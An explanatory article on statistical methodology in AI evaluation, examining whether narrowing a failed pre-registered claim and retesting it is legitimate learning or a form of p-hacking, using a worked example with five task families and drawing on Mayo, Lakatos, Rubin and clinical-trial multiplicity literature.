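# Narrowing a failed hypothesis and testing it again in AI evaluation

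## What it means to narrow a failed claim and test it again

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether a model can repair broken software or whether it flatters users. Some evaluators have adopted pre-registration from medicine and psychology. Before they see any results, they publish a dated record of the claim they will test, the data they will use and the analysis they will run. This makes a passing result easy to interpret but gives less guidance when the claim fails. After a failure, the evaluator may narrow the claim and test it again, repeating this until a version passes. This narrowing loop can look like learning from failure, but it can also look like a slow way of picking the answer the evaluator wanted.

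### The loop in numbers

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a tool, such as a code search engine, raises a model's success rate. The model makes 80 attempts with the tool and 80 without it in each of five task families, A to E. Before seeing the results, the evaluator registers the claim "the tool helps across all five families", meaning that the gain averaged over the five is above zero. With the tool, the success rate is 17.5 percentage points higher in family A (14 more successes out of 80), 3.75 points higher in B, unchanged in C, 5 points lower in D and 6.25 points lower in E. The average gain is 2 points.

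A 2-point difference could be due to chance. The null hypothesis, which the evaluator hopes to rule out, is that the tool has no effect on the model's success rate. Even if it has none, two sets of 80 attempts would rarely contain exactly the same number of successes, just as two sets of 80 coin flips rarely contain the same number of heads. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. For a model that succeeds about half the time, it is the square root of (0.25/80 + 0.25/80), or about 7.9 points in a single family. Averaging over five families cancels out some of the chance variation, dividing the standard error by the square root of five to give about 3.54 points.

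The observed gain divided by its standard error is called z, and here it is 2/3.54, or 0.57. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a z at least this high about 29% of the time, and this probability is the p-value. The evaluator had set the threshold at 1.96, which chance would reach 2.5% of the time if the tool had no effect. This 2.5% is the false-positive rate, the probability that the test passes a false claim. The test is one-sided, so only a gain can pass. Because 0.57 is far below 1.96, the result is a refusal, which here means a test result that misses the standard for accepting the claim, not an AI model declining a request.

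The evaluator then looks at family E, which did worst. Perhaps its tasks are so short that calling a tool wastes time. That sounds reasonable, so the evaluator drops E and tests the claim again on the other four families. The claim fails again, so the evaluator drops D next, and so on.

| Families in the claim | Mean gain (points) | Standard error | z | One-sided p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
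| A, B, C, D, E | 2.0 | 3.54 | 0.57 | 0.29 | refused |
| A, B, C, D | 4.1 | 3.95 | 1.03 | 0.15 | refused |
| A, B, C | 7.1 | 4.56 | 1.55 | 0.06 | refused |
| A, B | 10.6 | 5.59 | 1.90 | 0.029 | refused |
| A | 17.5 | 7.91 | 2.21 | 0.013 | passed |

The evaluator can now write that the tool raised success in family A by 17.5 points (p = 0.013). The arithmetic is correct, and nobody altered the data. The result comes from dropping the worst family, which raises the average gain by a larger proportion than the standard error. In the first step, the mean gain doubles while the standard error grows by about 12%.

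The 2.5% applies only to a single test of a claim chosen before seeing the data, but this evaluator ran five tests. The probability that at least one false claim passes in a set of tests is called the familywise error rate, and it is normally higher than the rate for each test alone. Evaluators who register several claims at once often control it directly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether language models follow the scoring rules they are given, holds it at 5% across five hypotheses by requiring stronger evidence than a single test would need.

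Another common safeguard in machine learning is the holdout, which is data set aside to check a claim or model formed on other data. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They chose their settings and wrote down their claims using a development pool, then ran the methods once, unchanged, on a separate test set. The evaluator with the tool has no holdout, because the 160 attempts that pointed to family A were also used to "confirm" it.

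### What the record is for, and where the worry came from

According to *Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's online statistics textbook, the purpose of registering a study is to let other people judge how severe a test was. A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail and a true claim would probably pass. Registering a study does not in itself make it better, and researchers can still change the plan afterward. If some participants turn out to be too drunk to answer the questions, excluding them may well make the test more severe, provided readers can see the change and the reason for it.

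AI evaluators have particular reason to worry about quiet changes because they write many of their criteria in ordinary language, which is easy to reword. For that reason, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a locked file that its authors will not edit even if they find a flaw in it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study of language models turning written theories into programs, fixed in advance which sentences its authors could write under each possible outcome. Under its rules, an attractive subgroup result or a near miss cannot replace the registered verdict. An evaluator bound by those rules could still have explored the table above, but the official result would still have been the one on its first line.

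Much of this caution goes back to *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which reported the deliberately absurd finding that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to a different song (p = 0.040). The data were real, but the three psychologists had also played a third song to some students and left them out, checked for significance after about every ten participants, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. They used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices in design, analysis and reporting that stay open when the researcher can already know how they affect the result. In their simulations of pure noise, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, being free to keep or drop one of three conditions raised the actual rate to 12.6%, and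 four such freedoms together raised it to 60.7%.

This can happen even when the evaluator runs only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes researchers who run a single, sensible test but would have run a different and equally sensible one had the data come out differently. Suppose the evaluator skips the loop, glances at the results, and tests only family A, but would have tested B if B had done best. The forking paths are all the claims the evaluator might have reached in this way. In the example there are 31, one for each possible group of the five families. Dropping the worst family each time picks out the best-looking group of every size, so the loop, which runs at most five tests, ends in a pass exactly when at least one of the 31 claims would have passed.

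Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) named the practice of presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come before them. The name is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". FORRT's *HARKing*, a glossary entry from a network that teaches open research methods, gives the example of a researcher who finds an effect in one subgroup and writes an introduction to match. An evaluator who sees the results and then writes "we expected the tool to help in family A" is HARKing. Publishing the whole table avoids this pretence, but the p-value in the last row is still just as hard to interpret.

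### Four ways to shrink a claim

Dropping families is the most visible kind of narrowing, because the claim then covers fewer cases. A famous precedent has almost the same numbers. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could foresee which of two curtains would hide a picture. Lakens points out in his chapter that the headline result came from only one of five types of picture, the erotic ones, with a p-value of 0.013. Bem replied to critics that earlier research had singled out erotic images and that the hypothesis did not come from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken saw no reason to doubt his account of his motives, but they thought other patterns in the data would have supported the theory equally well. Without a registered analysis, readers had no good way to settle the matter.

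A claim about fewer cases is usually a new claim rather than part of the original one, so it needs evidence of its own. For example, a tool could raise the average over five families without helping in family A, or help in A without changing the average.

An evaluator can also keep all five families and change the outcome measured. If the tool does not raise the share of tasks completed, the evaluator can test whether it raises the share half-completed or shortens the time taken. *P-hacking and the garden of forking paths*, a teaching page, gives the everyday example of finding no significant change after six months and then trying twelve. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, being able to choose among two related outcomes and their average nearly doubled the false-positive rate, from 5% to 9.5%.

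Some changes of outcome are plainly repairs, though. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) searched a language model's internal activity for traces of the path the model did not take through a small symbolic maze. The original target was the end point of that path. An early check of 300 trial mazes showed that the end point always carried the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so anything able to find the lowest number could have passed. Sion replaced the target before recording any of the model's internal activity, so no result on the main question could have influenced the choice.

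The evaluator could also loosen the threshold after the refusals by deciding that a one-sided false-positive rate of 5% is good enough. The threshold would then fall from 1.96 to about 1.64, and the loop would stop one step earlier, with the claim that the tool helps in A and B together. In his chapter, Lakens describes an old form of this trick, which the psychologist David Bakan discussed in 1966. A researcher plans a two-sided test, gets p = 0.08, decides that a one-sided test was appropriate all along, and reports p = 0.04. Anyone who follows that policy has a false-positive rate of 10%, not 5%.

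The evaluator can claim a smaller effect instead of lowering the standard of proof. "The tool does not reduce average success by 5 points or more" covers all five families and passes immediately, since the observed gain is 7 points above that floor and 7/3.54 is 1.98. This claim is worth testing, but the choice of 5 points is suspicious because a floor at 4 would have failed.

Adding conditions is the subtlest of the four. "The tool helps on tasks that take more than ten steps" may cover the same attempts as "the tool helps in family A", but it also offers a reason and predicts results on tasks that nobody has run yet. In a summary of his paper *The Costs of HARKing*, the psychologist Mark Rubin imagines a markswoman, Jane, whose record suggests that she is a good shot who can't adjust for wind. The sensible next step is to have her shoot on both windy and calm days.

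AI agents also add conditions to failed claims. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026), where agents share notes on visual grid puzzles, one agent failed a puzzle after misreading a marker square and concluded that such markers do not control how shapes are placed. Another agent pointed to a solved puzzle in which a marker did matter, once the solver compared the centres of the shapes. The system marked only the failed version of the idea as false and kept the rest to try.

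### Three questions to ask of any retry

Whether a retry is legitimate depends a good deal on whether the data is fresh, meaning that it played no part in choosing the claim being tested. All five verdicts in the table come from the same 800 attempts. Suppose the evaluator had instead stopped after the first refusal, looked through the results, settled on family A, and run 160 new attempts there. If the tool does nothing in family A, the new test has a 2.5% chance of passing the claim, however the evaluator chose it.

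Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another run of an AI experiment often takes seconds and costs pennies, but this also makes it easy to keep running variations until one works. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the same problem, since researchers can repeatedly run and inspect a model that is already public. It proposes registering the study for a model that has not yet been released.

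Sion's study was stricter than most about reusing test data. Sion opened a sealed test set once, and the registered claim failed badly. The decoder found the untaken path in both members of a matched pair of mazes 2.0% of the time, against 19.5% for a simple method that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion then treated the test set as used up, went back to the development data to look for what had gone wrong, and labeled every finding from it "exploratory". Using the test set only once avoids the technical question of how much information each use reveals.

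Readers also need to know whether the evaluator disclosed the earlier failed claims. They will interpret "The tool helps in family A, p = 0.013" very differently if they know that four broader claims failed first, even though the data are identical. Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to report every experimental condition, including the ones that failed. Vaccaro would extend this to work done before registration, so a researcher who tried fifteen wordings of a prompt before registering one would have to mention all fifteen. This history matters even if there was no misconduct, because the researcher may have chosen the final wording for giving the expected result.

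Rubin considers it never acceptable to build a hypothesis from the results, but he would allow a researcher to leave out a failed hypothesis if the test was poor and the hypothesis has no bearing on the conclusions. The evaluator's four refusals bear directly on the conclusion, so even this exception would not cover leaving them out.

It also matters whether the evaluator fixed the rule for narrowing beforehand. Suppose the original registration had included this rule: "If the claim fails, we will drop the family with the lowest gain and test again, up to four times." Anyone could then work out how often the whole procedure passes a false claim, and set the threshold for passing accordingly. If the evaluator instead decides each step after seeing the last result, nobody can calculate that rate, because nobody knows what the evaluator would have done with different results. Vaccaro's template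 for registering AI experiments allows for staged designs of this kind. For instance, a researcher might register that if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, the model will get 500 more tokens of context.

Writing the rule down does not lower the error rate by itself. Gelman and Loken stress that a choice that follows mechanically from the data still depends on the data. A claim that the rule was written beforehand is also only as reliable as the record supporting it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives an unusually frank account of its own record. Its authors vouch for their own plan, and the outside timestamp proves only that the plan existed before grading, by which time some of the model outputs already existed.

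The answers can be mixed. After the failed test, Sion designed a new experiment, generated new mazes for it and reported the earlier failure in full, but had not written a rule at the start for what the redesign would be. The new experiment found no clear sign of the untaken path either. A further confirmatory test on about 600 groups of mazes would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one suggested by the new data. Sion decided not to run it and not to adjust the decoder again.

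There are three main positions on narrowing a failed claim and testing it again. One is that it gives the evaluator back the freedom that pre-registration took away, because the evaluator chooses the new claim based on the results. Another is that it is ordinary learning, since a failed claim carries information about what is true and a sensible person revises the claim to fit. The third is that retries are acceptable only if the evaluator compensates for them with fresh data or a stricter standard of proof.

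## The case that narrowing restores the researcher's freedom

A registered test with a threshold of 1.96 passes a false claim 2.5% of the time. Critics of the narrowing loop argue, mostly from arithmetic, that an evaluator who keeps retrying loses that protection. Suppose the tool has no effect in any of the five families, so every version of the claim is false and the evaluator should end with a refusal. How often a false version passes instead depends on whether the evaluator collects new data for each try and how they decide what to drop.

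### Five tries with a useless tool

In the simplest case, the evaluator runs a new set of attempts for every version. Each false claim has a 2.5% chance of passing its test, and the five results are independent because the data are new each time. The chance that all five fail is 0.975⁵, or 88.1%, so the chance that at least one false claim passes is 11.9%. How the evaluator chose the versions makes no difference, since earlier results can't affect the chance variation in new attempts. The chance of a false pass is already 4.9% with a single retry, and it exceeds 50% with 28 tries.

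Now suppose the evaluator reuses the original 800 attempts, but decided before seeing them to drop family E first, then D, C and B. The tests share data, so their results tend to agree. *The Optimal Design of Clinical Trials with Potential Biomarker Effects* (2020) gives the correlation between z-scores for two nested groups as the square root of the smaller group's share of the larger one. The correlation between the test on four families and the test on all five is therefore √0.8, or 0.89, so a claim that failed on all five will probably fail on four. For family A alone and all five, the correlation is 0.45.

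Medical statisticians worked out this case long ago, for trials in which data are tested repeatedly as they accumulate. Suppose a clinical trial enrolls five equal batches of patients, and its organisers test all the data collected so far after each batch. The first test covers one batch and the last covers all five. The evaluator's tests cover five families, then four, and so on down to one. This is the same series in reverse, and the order doesn't affect whether at least one test exceeds 1.96. Graf, Wassmer and colleagues (2018) describe this match between nested subgroups and repeated looks at accumulating data in *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses*. They warn that thresholds designed for repeated looks can fail if results vary more in some subgroups than in others. Every family in the example has the same standard error, so the match holds.

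In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the effect of repeated looks at the data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reported a survey in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. Pocock's table shows that five looks at a two-sided 5% threshold, which counts a difference in either direction, produce a false positive 14% of the time. The evaluator's test counts only gains, so its rate is about half that, or 7%.

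Because the tests overlap, the false positive rate climbs slowly. In Pocock's table it reaches 19% after ten looks and 37% after 100. Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 100 looks in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* and got 37.6%. At the same threshold, 100 tests, each on fresh data, would produce at least one false positive 99.4% of the time. An evaluator might also add new attempts between rounds of narrowing. *Multiplicity for a Group Sequential Trial with Biomarker Subpopulations* (2020) extends the theory to trials that test several nested groups on several dates.

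The evaluator in the example took a greater risk by looking at the results and dropping the worst family each time. The exact rate for this is hard to calculate, but we can find a lower limit. The last version of the claim covers only the best family, so the loop always ends in a pass if any single family has a z above 1.96. Each of the five independent families has a 2.5% chance of this, so at least one does 11.9% of the time. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because an average over several families can pass even when no single family does.

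The upper limit uses the square root of the sum of the squares of the positive scores among the five z-scores. The z for any group of k families is the sum of their scores divided by √k, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't exceed this square root. In the example, the positive scores are 2.21 for A and 0.47 for B, so the square root is 2.26, just above the 2.21 that passed. If the tool does nothing, each score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The square root then exceeds 1.96 about 5% of the time with one positive score, 27.9% with three, and 57.2% with five. Weighting each possible number of positive scores by how often it occurs gives an overall rate of 22.6%.

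| How the evaluator makes the tries | Chance that at least one false claim passes |
|---|---|
| One test, no retries | 2.5% |
| Five versions on the same data, in an order fixed beforehand | about 7% |
| Five versions, each on fresh data | 11.9% |
| Five versions on the same data, dropping the worst family each time | between 11.9% and 22.6% |

Fresh data stops the evaluator from favouring a claim because it was lucky the first time, but every new test is another chance for a false claim to pass by luck. Five tests on fresh data are more likely to produce at least one false positive than five tests run in a fixed order on the old data, because tests that share data tend to give the same result.

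All these figures are for an evaluator who can only drop whole families. Many evaluations have more than five categories, and with 100, the chance that at least one passes by itself is 92%.

### Severity

Lakens explains the purpose of pre-registration with the idea of a severe test, which owes most to the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) requires at a minimum that data agreeing with a claim not count as evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find such agreement even if the claim was false. Mayo calls such a case "bad evidence, no test".

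This requirement applies to the whole method that led to a claim. A false claim would fail the test in the last row of the evaluator's table 97.5% of the time. But the evaluator narrowed the hypothesis until something passed, and might well have ended up with B or D if family A had done badly. If the tool were useless, the evaluator would get a passing result this way five to nine times as often as the reported 2.5%.

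With five families, the loop rejects every version at least 77% of the time when the tool does nothing, so it's fairer to call the final claim weakly tested than untested. With 100 categories, it's reasonable to say that some version is "practically guaranteed" to pass.

Mayo (2025) uses the term "biasing selection effects" for choices of data, hypothesis or test criterion that violate the minimum requirement, seriously alter how well the test meets it, or make that impossible to assess. An evaluator who always drops the worst family changes the error rate, but others can still bound it. If the evaluator improvises each step, nobody can bound it, and Mayo also counts a test as having low severity when its error rate can't be calculated.

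A later part of Mayo's book, *Tour III Auditing* (2018), describes a fictional drug company boss, Dr. Hack, whose drug fails on all ten outcomes registered for its trials, including the main one, where the p-value is 0.52. Hack has an analyst keep dividing the data into subgroups until one shows a benefit, then tells shareholders and doctors that the drug works. Hack's defenders say that scientists should be free to explore, and Mayo agrees. But Hack presents the benefit as a result that would be hard to get with a useless drug, when a search like that can easily find one even if the drug does nothing.

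Mayo also describes a real case that resembles dropping the worst family. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients joined trials at Duke University based on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would suit them. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers had checked the model's predictions only on the samples that fitted it best, after removing over half of the originals. When researchers at another cancer center kept the test data separate, the model predicted no better than chance.

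Searching isn't always a problem. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, argues that whether using data twice is a problem depends on how severe the test is. If police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database, every non-match strengthens the case against the person who finally matches. This works because they already know that somebody left the sample and that false matches are rare. The evaluator doesn't know that the tool helps anywhere, so finding no benefit in four families does nothing to strengthen the result in the fifth. If other evidence had already shown that the tool helps in exactly one family, the evaluator's search would be more like the police's.

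### Inflated gains

The claim that survives also tends to overstate the effect. A claim about one family passes only if the observed gain is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 15.5 points. If the true gain in family A were 5 points, a single registered test would pass about 9% of the time, and the average gain reported in those passes would be about 19 points, nearly four times the true gain.

Narrowing makes this worse because estimates for narrower claims have larger standard errors. The claim about all five families could have passed with an average gain of 6.9 points, less than half the gain required for family A. An evaluator who keeps narrowing until a claim passes will therefore tend to report larger effects for narrower claims, even if the tool works no better in the remaining families.

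Picking the best family adds another bias, because the best of five will show an average gain of about 9.2 points even if the tool does nothing. New attempts in that family would remove this bias, since luck in the first round doesn't carry over. But the 15.5-point minimum would remain, so publishing only the passes would still exaggerate the gain. Medicine has a similar problem even without deliberate narrowing. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials in which the results most often reported as significant exaggerated the effect on average, and intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only about 90%.

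### Registering each version in turn

The evaluator might respond by registering every version. After the first refusal, they file a second dated record for families A to D, then a third for A to C, and so on. Every record is accurate, and every test follows its record exactly.

If all five tests use the same 800 attempts, however, only the first record is a pre-registration. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) warn that registering in stages loses its value if an early stage reveals anything about the outcomes of a later one. Here the evaluator knew the gain in every family before filing the second record. In *How to Crack Pre-registration*, Yamada (2018) calls the dishonest form of this "PARKing", for "pre-registering after the results are known". The evaluator isn't hiding anything, but the dates on the last four records still don't protect against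 fitting the hypothesis to known results.

Putting the whole sequence into the first record doesn't solve this either. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who registers a series of rules for excluding data and stops at the first one that gives p < 0.05. Anyone who read the record would notice this, but the p-value would still be invalid unless the researcher tightened the threshold to allow for the whole series.

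When each version is tested on fresh data, all five records are genuine pre-registrations. Critics object that the evaluator still chooses which version to test next and when to stop. A single registration removes both choices because, if the test rejects the hypothesis, that rejection is the official answer.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of commitment matters. *Preregistration and Transparency* describes a comparison of heart disease trials before and after researchers had to register their main outcome. Of 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But if committing to an outcome in advance did cause much of it, letting researchers register a new outcome after each failure could reverse that effect.

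Yamada describes two ways to exploit this freedom. "Infinite re-experimenting" means repeating an experiment until it supports the hypothesis. "Overissuing" means registering many nearly identical experiments and reporting only the successes. Journal reviewers find overissuing hard to detect because they don't see a researcher's other registrations. An evaluator who keeps narrowing a hypothesis and testing it on fresh data accumulates similar registrations one at a time. If the evaluator cites only the last one, the work looks like a single clean test.

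The evaluator could prevent this by publishing all five, but researchers often leave out registered claims. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared registrations with the articles that followed and found that 52% of the studies it assessed omitted at least one registered hypothesis. Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, add that some researchers may mention a registration only when the result is positive, to make the result more convincing.

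The philosopher Mariusz Maziarz takes the criticism further in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. Maziarz argues that even if ideal registrations left researchers no choices once a study began, they would still choose which study to register. Results often depend on small details of design, and journals reward findings that differ from earlier ones, so research teams have a reason to register designs they expect to give a new answer. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", short for preregistered p-hacking. Even if 20 teams registered the same study of a useless treatment, on average one would report a false positive at the 5% level.

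Maziarz writes about many teams in a field trying to contradict earlier results, whereas here a single evaluator tries to rescue an earlier claim by narrowing it after each failure. But if one evaluator tests five false versions in turn on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 11.9%, the same as if five teams had tested one version each. The lone evaluator also knows exactly how the last version failed, which helps in choosing one that will pass.

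If a drug company knows which patients benefit most, it can pre-hack without relying on luck by registering a trial that enrolls only them. Maziarz's example is the cancer drug trastuzumab. Trials that selected patients by a biological marker reported large effects, while a later trial that left out the patients most likely to benefit found no significant effect. Narrowing of this kind can lead to a true claim. The main danger, which the false-positive rates in the table don't measure, is that readers will apply the claim to patients unlike those enrolled.

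### What each registered test guarantees

Each test on fresh data is valid by itself, as defenders of serial registration can reply, but repeated testing still gives more evaluators a false positive. Suppose 1,000 evaluators with useless tools each register and test up to five versions on fresh data, stopping if one passes. About 25 pass on the first try. The other 975 narrow their claims and try again, about 24 of them pass, and so on. Together they run about 4,756 tests, and 2.5% of those pass, which is the rate the threshold allows. But about 119 of the 1,000 evaluators end up with a registered, statistically significant result in favour of a tool that does nothing, compared with 25 if they had all stopped after one test.

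The guarantee therefore covers a particular false claim that an evaluator is about to test on fresh data. That claim has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever happened earlier. The guarantee doesn't cover how often evaluators end up with a success to announce, or claims that they chose by looking at the same data. An evaluator who picks family A because it did best is really testing whether the best of five families exceeds 1.96, which happens 11.9% of the time with a useless tool. Patra and Jha make the more general point that a statistical guarantee holds only for the design behind it, including how the researcher selected what to report.

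Some statisticians think the number of tries shouldn't affect the evidence. *Tour III Auditing* quotes the epidemiologist Steven Goodman, who objected to adjusting for "considerations that have nothing to do with the data". Many who share this view prefer the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Mayo replies that searching can make a Bayes factor look impressive too. In the example, a true gain of 17.5 points would make the result in family A 11.6 times as likely as no effect would. For any version that passes the loop, the best-fitting effect makes the result at least 6.8 times as likely as no effect would, so a useless tool will produce a ratio that high at least 11.9% of the time. Mayo accepts that Bayesians can guard against this, for instance by giving such hypotheses a low starting probability, but using the ratio doesn't by itself require this.

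The relevant error rate depends on how people will use the result. Rubin (2025), a critic of some of the claims made for pre-registration, notes that Mayo requires error rates to be relevant to the conclusion as well as low. If a company wants to use the tool only in family A and would have ignored a success anywhere else, it can rely on the 2.5% error rate from a fresh test there. If it would have bought the tool after any of the five versions passed, its risk of buying a useless one is 11.9%. Statisticians disagree about how often researchers are in the second company's position. The case for treating narrowing as ordinary learning depends partly on the view that they usually aren't.

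## The case that narrowing is ordinary learning

People who defend narrowing can accept all these error rates and still disagree with the critics. An evaluator who suspects that a claim was too broad has good reason to look for the part that is true, as mathematicians often do. The difficulty is telling whether the narrower claim reflects something the evaluator learned or only avoids the failed result.

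### Three ways to answer a counterexample

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) imagined a class arguing about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus the edges, plus the faces, always seems to be 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof in which you imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. You then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, and remove the triangles one at a time until one is left. Cutting out the face lowers the total by 1, and the later steps don't change it. The last triangle has a total of 1 (3 − 3 + 1), so the solid's total must have been 2.

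A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has a total of 4. A classmate replies that this isn't a polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. The classmate meets each further counterexample with another new definition. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. One exasperated student suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, and Lakatos notes that a mathematician had seriously proposed this in 1860. An evaluator would be monster-barring if they decided, after the refusal, that family E had never contained proper tests of the tool, because the claim would then cover less even though its wording hadn't changed.

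Another student accepts the counterexamples and restricts the claim to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure", a move called exception-barring. The teacher prefers it to monster-barring but asks how anyone can know that the list of exceptions is complete. The student then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That may be safe, but it leaves out many solids that obey the formula, and the student still hasn't used the proof to find out what went wrong. In the evaluator's table, dropping E, then D, then C is also exception-barring, since each step adds one exception. Going straight to family A would be like the student's retreat to convex polyhedra.

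The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the formula. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, which has a total of 0, the proof fails because the surface won't stretch flat after one face is cut out. The formula now covers only solids that will stretch flat after losing a face. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, a lemma being a smaller claim that a proof relies on. The condition came from the picture frame, but it also excludes the hollow cube.

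It doesn't deal with a small cube sitting on top of a larger one, which has a total of 3. The problem this time is the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube. A student expects the teacher to allow only triangular faces, which would exclude even an ordinary cube. Instead, the teacher adds the condition the proof actually needs, that every diagonal cuts a face into two pieces. A single diagonal across a ring leaves it in one piece, so the condition excludes the stacked cubes but keeps the ordinary cube.

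Exception-barring records where the formula has failed so far. Lemma-incorporation also explains the failures, so a mathematician can use it on a solid nobody has examined yet. According to a passage from *Proofs and Refutations* quoted in the blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), mathematicians then check whether the new concept turns up in other proofs, and the old counterexamples become examples in new fields of inquiry.

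An evaluator can do something similar by asking why they expected the search tool to help. Presumably the tool finds code that the model needs but lacks, and the model then uses it. Suppose the logs show that in families D and E the prompt already contained all the relevant code, so the searches returned nothing new. The evaluator could then claim that the tool helps when the prompt lacks code that the task depends on. Unlike the claim that the tool helps in family A, this claim predicts that the tool will start to help in family E if someone removes relevant code from the prompts, and will stop helping in family A if someone supplies all of it.

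The two cases differ greatly, though, because the students can count the hollow cube's corners, edges and faces and see that it breaks the formula, whereas the evaluator doesn't know that family E is an exception. Its result is less than one standard error below zero. If the tool had exactly the same effect in all five families, chance would spread the results at least this widely about 21% of the time. The evaluator may therefore be explaining a difference that doesn't exist.

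### When a change is ad hoc

Philosophers call a change to a theory ad hoc when its only purpose is to save the theory from a bad result. Karl Popper accepted a change only if it made the theory easier to refute. Lakatos later asked that the revised theory also predict something new, and that at least some of its new predictions turn out to be right.

Dropping family E fails both tests, because it leaves one family fewer in which the claim could be wrong and predicts nothing new. The claim about missing code passes Popper's test immediately, because it makes predictions about tasks nobody has run. It passes Lakatos's only if some of those predictions prove correct in new attempts. An ad hoc claim may still be true, as the formula is for convex polyhedra, but the results that prompted the change don't independently support it.

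Popper's approach is less strict about how a researcher reached a hypothesis. Rubin (2025) explains in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that Popper judged a test by the public relationship between hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge. He disregarded the researcher's private motives because rivals with different biases would criticise the result anyway. But he did want the evidence to be improbable given existing knowledge and to refute a serious rival hypothesis.

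The obvious alternative explanation for family A's result is that the tool does nothing and A came first by luck. If so, the best of the five families would show a gain of at least 17.5 points about 6.5% of the time. That is above the evaluator's own 2.5% threshold, so the result isn't strong enough to reject luck as the explanation. Critics need to know that there were five families to make this comparison.

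### One claim, one test

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think the familywise error rate is usually the wrong thing to look at. Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of *Epidemiology* according to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), made the case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). In his view, routine adjustment treats chance as the default explanation for what researchers observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws. Stricter thresholds also make researchers miss real effects, and he thought scientists should be more willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

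The loss he describes can be large. If the tool really adds 17.5 points in family A, a single test at the usual threshold detects the gain about 60% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five tests, the threshold for z rises from 1.96 to 2.58, and the chance of detecting the gain falls to 36%.

Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, also call the concern "unwarranted". They complain that people often doubt a finding because of its context rather than its methods. Andrew Frane defends adjustment against part of Rothman's criticism. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive even when some of the effects are real, so a researcher can use it without believing that everything is due to chance.

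Rubin makes a more precise objection in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024). In his example, a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, each with a 5% error rate. If there are no differences, the claim "they differ on at least one science" has a 14.3% chance of passing, because a false positive on any of the three tests would support it. The claim "they differ on biology" depends on only one test, so its error rate stays at 5%. Rubin says this holds even if the researcher makes millions of other claims from the same data. A researcher who adjusts the threshold for multiple tests but draws conclusions only about the separate sciences loses statistical power unnecessarily.

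*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) applies this reasoning to selected results. (A Type I error is a false positive.) Suppose a researcher tests for a gender difference in liking ice cream across several European countries and reports only France. Rubin argues that this may bias a claim about Europe, but not a claim about France. By the same reasoning, the evaluator who reports a gain in family A can use the ordinary 2.5% threshold as long as the claim is only about family A. Rubin thinks this holds even if the researcher never mentions the other tests.

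Rubin thinks researchers normally make claims about single hypotheses. He cites a review of 109 articles from two journals, in which every instance of multiple testing consisted of single tests of separate hypotheses. He accepts that selective reporting can mislead people, but calls the resulting mistakes theoretical errors, which a statistical test's error rate was not meant to cover. An example is reading a result about France as a result about Europe.

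Much of the dispute depends on whether the person asking cares about one particular family or is reading all the reported successes. Suppose the 1,000 evaluators with useless tools now each check five families and report the best one if it passes. About 119 will still report a success, with roughly 24 successes in each family. A false claim about family A therefore appears in only about 2.4% of the evaluations, so Rubin is right about the rate for that particular claim. But anyone who reads the 119 reports will see only false claims, each with a p-value below 2.5%. Rubin warns against treating the error rate as the probability that a reported finding is false, but readers usually want something close to that probability, and the rate for family A alone doesn't provide it.

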